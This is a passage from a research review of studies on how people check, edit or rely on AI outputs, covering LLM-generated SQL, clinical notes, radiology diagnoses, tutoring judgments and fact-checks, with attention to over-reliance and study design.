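The differences could easily be due to chance. Most participants said the step-by-step explanation helped them find errors, but half said it didn't help them fix the errors. The explanation's menus could only replace one item with another, so anyone who needed to add or delete a clause had to edit the SQL. The result is therefore stronger evidence against explanations with menus than against sentences that people can rewrite, as in STEPS.

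The analysis may also understate what the tools achieved. When participants ignored the assigned tool and edited the SQL by hand, the researchers counted the task as direct editing. Experts used the step-by-step explanation on 53% of the queries that came with it, compared with 86% for novices, so experts accounted for a larger share of the tasks counted as direct editing. Because every query started out wrong, the study couldn't measure how often people introduce errors into correct ones.

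### Analysts with a GPT-4o interface

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, used a freelancing site to recruit 20 analysts and graduate students who already knew SQL, a group closer to professional users. They randomly assigned ten to use a commercial interface running GPT-4o and ten to write queries by hand in Snowflake, a database platform. Everyone answered the same 12 questions about books, geography and US legislators.

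The GPT-4o interface let users intervene at two points. It first proposed relevant tables, and the user picked the ones the model should use. GPT-4o then wrote a query, which the user could edit, regenerate or change through a chat before running it.

| Outcome | GPT-4o interface | Writing SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Mean time per question | 418 s | 629 s |
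| Right answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that looked plausible | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |

People worked about a third faster with GPT-4o but got fewer answers right, so the two groups gave about as many right answers in the same amount of time. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The GPT-4o results also include one participant for whom the system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, accuracy with GPT-4o was 50%.

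More than half of the wrong answers in each group had no visible sign of a problem. One question was how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people using GPT-4o submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams, and it returned 39 authors instead of 21. The query ran normally and 39 is a believable number, so only someone who compared the query with the question, or read through the names, would have noticed the error.

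The study compares a whole interface with manual work, so it can't isolate the effect of editing. The software also didn't record GPT-4o's first version of each query. The users' changes helped overall if fewer than 46% of those versions were right, and did more harm than good if more were. A third group that ran GPT-4o's queries unedited would have shown which was the case, with little extra work.

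### When the model can repair the query itself

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, measured what the model could do alone. They gave 16 people, six of them professionals, four faulty SQL queries to debug, all of which even database experts would find hard. Participants had up to 20 minutes per query. They could use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, for three of the queries and only a search engine for the fourth.

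With ChatGPT, participants finished 32 of 43 attempts and got 23 right. With only a search engine, they finished 5 of 16 and got one right. GPT-5.4 working alone repaired 90–100% of the queries in tests repeated ten times for each task and prompt.

Part of the gap arose because participants gave the model too little information. Of 60 prompts that included or referred to SQL, 33 gave neither the task's requirements nor a description of the tables. Some participants withheld information on purpose. One student asked for "just a small hint", and a professional left out the requirements in case they influenced the model's reading of the query. They wanted to understand the problem or get an independent opinion, and for a student, understanding the problem may be worth a few wrong answers.

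Participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding the task and the faulty query, but only 1.3 minutes fixing it and 1.3 minutes checking the result. A tool that only made editing faster would therefore save little time. Participants who had used ChatGPT still answered only 14 of 24 comprehension questions correctly.

The models behind STEPS and SQLucid gave users a wrong query about half the time, so users had far more errors to fix than they would with a model that can repair nearly every query by itself. People may still be needed when the question is unclear, but Sullivan and colleagues couldn't test this because their tasks stated the requirements in full.

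### Clinical notes that doctors can edit

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, that interviews patients by text but gives them no medical advice. After the interview, it drafts a message to the patient and a note with four sections: what the patient reported, what examinations and tests found, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. In the study, physicians reviewed the note and message beside the transcript, could edit any section, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

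The software writes the diagnosis and the plan before the physician reads the history, so a physician who corrects the history also has to work out which later sections depend on the error. If the chain paused after the history, the model could use the correction when writing the diagnosis and the plan.

In 60 simulated consultations with actors, the researchers compared the AI's interviews and notes with those of two groups of clinicians, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of early-career physicians. The clinicians, like the AI, were barred from giving advice. Independent physicians rated the AI's work higher on most measures, and the decisions based on it were better. Physicians could edit the notes in all three groups, so the comparison does not measure what the edits added.

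Vedadi and colleagues designed the system this way partly because regulations reserve diagnosis and treatment decisions for licensed professionals. These regulations determine who is accountable for those decisions, but they aren't evidence that the review catches errors.

*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) tests how corrections affect a system's accuracy. The researchers inserted cues at points where a diagnosis by several AI agents could go wrong. The system was right in 50% of cases without a cue. A cue that named the correct category of disease raised this to 56%, and adding the reasoning behind the cue raised it to 60%. Wrong cues lowered accuracy to 48%, with or without reasoning.

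The paper calls the effects of right and wrong cues nearly symmetrical, but right cues produced gains of 6 and 10 points, while wrong cues produced a loss of only 2. The loss may be small because half the diagnoses were wrong to begin with, so wrong cues could reduce accuracy only in the other half. The same cues could do more damage in a more accurate system. The researchers also decided in advance whether each cue would be right, so the experiment can't show how often a doctor would supply a right one.

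### Radiologists who could read the reasoning

The strongest medical experiment let doctors see the model's reasoning but not change it. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience in medicine. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

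The table's last column shows the share of the model's wrong diagnoses that the radiologists also gave. Where it shows a range, the two figures are for cases where the accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Output shown | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Model's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% |
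| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points | 65% for its first choice | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, 7.2 points better than with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis.

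The gain over the bare diagnosis seems to have come instead from GPT-4 being right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, and from radiologists accepting its right answers more often (91–94% of the time, compared with 81–90%). Reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the model's errors. In another analysis, limited to cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94% with reasoning and 90% without, which was not a significant difference.

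The radiologists had the scans, so they could check the model's reasoning against independent evidence. Even so, the model alone was more accurate than any of the groups. The experiment didn't test what happens when a radiologist corrects a misreading of a scan and has GPT-4 continue from the correction.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't help in every medical study. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The benefit shrank considerably when the model's output was biased, and adding the reasoning didn't restore it.

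### Doctors who checked finished text

Two other medical studies had no intermediate steps to review. In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and revised others by telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but was less precise and introduced errors. Many edits adapted a generic answer to the hospital's practices or its patients' expectations. A model would need local information as well as medical knowledge to make those changes.

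Written requests to a planner carry the same risk. With only nine doctors, though, the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which researchers randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and took 519 seconds per case, compared with 74% and 565 seconds for the others. Neither difference was significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but physicians who had access to it gained little.

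### Tutors and crowd workers

Studies of students and crowd workers would understate the value of human review if professionals were much better at rejecting wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, by recognising specific effort instead of just writing "good job". Three experts had decided the correct answers.

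Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. The table shows three of the conditions: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, and the verdict with written reasoning. The researchers chose the responses so that GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20.

| Group and condition | Right overall | Wrong when GPT-4 was wrong | Wrong when GPT-4 was right | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.1% | 6.7 s |
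| Tutors, verdict | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% | 5.9 s |
| Tutors, verdict and reasoning | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% | 10.3 s |
| Crowd workers, no AI | 71.4% | 53.6% | 22.3% | 7.2 s |
| Crowd workers, verdict | 74.2% | 75.5% | 13.4% | 6.9 s |
| Crowd workers, verdict and reasoning | 74.8% | 79.7% | 11.5% | 11.9 s |

Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to accept GPT-4's verdict, both when it was right and when it was wrong (over-reliance). Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, although people took much longer. The other two conditions highlighted the parts of the response that GPT-4 considered effective, one with the written reasoning and one without it. Highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance.

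The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. For tutors, adding the reasoning raised errors by 9 points on items GPT-4 got wrong and lowered them by 5 points on items it got right. At those rates, reasoning would reduce the tutors' accuracy if GPT-4 were wrong on more than about 36% of items. Below that share, it would improve their accuracy because they would accept more of the model's right answers, though they would still miss more of its errors.

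Tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than crowd workers did, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy was lower. Chen and colleagues treat this as a contrast between experts and novices. But without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the crowd workers, who had just completed the same short training module. The study therefore can't show what happens when reviewers know more than the model does.

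### Evidence beside a fact-check

An interface can show source documents as well as reasoning, as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants were crowd workers, not professional fact-checkers. Each saw eight claims with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, the model's stated certainty and two documents they could open on the same screen. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

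One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. The explanations made no significant difference to these rates. Participants said they had relied on the documents for 68% of their decisions and on the explanation for 52%.

The explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55–57% with one. People who trusted the system more also relied less on the documents. An explanation can therefore save reading time, but the people who trust it most may be the least likely to notice when it misrepresents its source.

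Warren and colleagues write that access to the underlying evidence has "powerful effects", but everyone in the experiment had that access. Without a group that lacked the documents, the experiment can't show how many errors the documents prevented. It does show that people will read evidence that is easy to access, and that they don't always judge it well. The interface hid the names of the sources, yet some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

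### Systematic reviews, finance and law

The table sorts the studies by what people could do with the AI's work.

| Field | Could edit an intermediate output | Could only read the reasoning or evidence | Checked or used finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database work | Tian and colleagues; *SQLucid*; *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*; Ipeirotis and Zheng; Sullivan and colleagues | | |
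| Medicine | Vedadi and colleagues | Spitzer and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues; the 2024 trial with 50 physicians |
| Tutoring | | Chen and colleagues | |
| Fact-checking | | Warren and colleagues | |

The table doesn't cover systematic reviews, finance or law. Direct tests may exist in these fields, but this report hasn't discussed any so far.

For systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, the nearest evidence comes from *Iterated Decomposition*, in which developers repaired Elicit's clinical-trial tasks. It shows that developers who have the right answers can trace an extraction error to a particular step, but a reviewer working on new papers doesn't have those answers. Researchers could test whether reviewers catch errors fairly easily, because two reviewers often extract the same data independently and their agreed values could serve as the right answers. Experienced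 reviewers could then edit the passage the model had selected, only read it, or see just the extracted value. The researchers would need to count both the errors the reviewers fixed and the correct values they made wrong.

In the closest human study in finance, crowd workers edited plans for simulated bank transactions. Few of them repaired the plan that merged two currency trades, but they had no money at stake and no particular training. An accountant might spot the missing trade at once, or might approve the plan because it looked routine. Singh and Pawar measured how errors spread through a report in their financial pipeline, but they had no human reviewers, so their results don't show whether an accountant would catch such an error.

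Legal analysis resembles these experiments even less. The fact-checking study is the closest, because its participants compared a conclusion with documents, but they weren't lawyers and each claim had a known verdict. Some legal questions have clear answers, such as whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted passage, and software can check those against a database of cases. But whether the case supports the argument is a matter of judgement. To test whether lawyers correct steps that require this judgement well, researchers would first need a panel of lawyers to agree on the answers, and would have to leave out or score separately the questions on which the panel disagreed.
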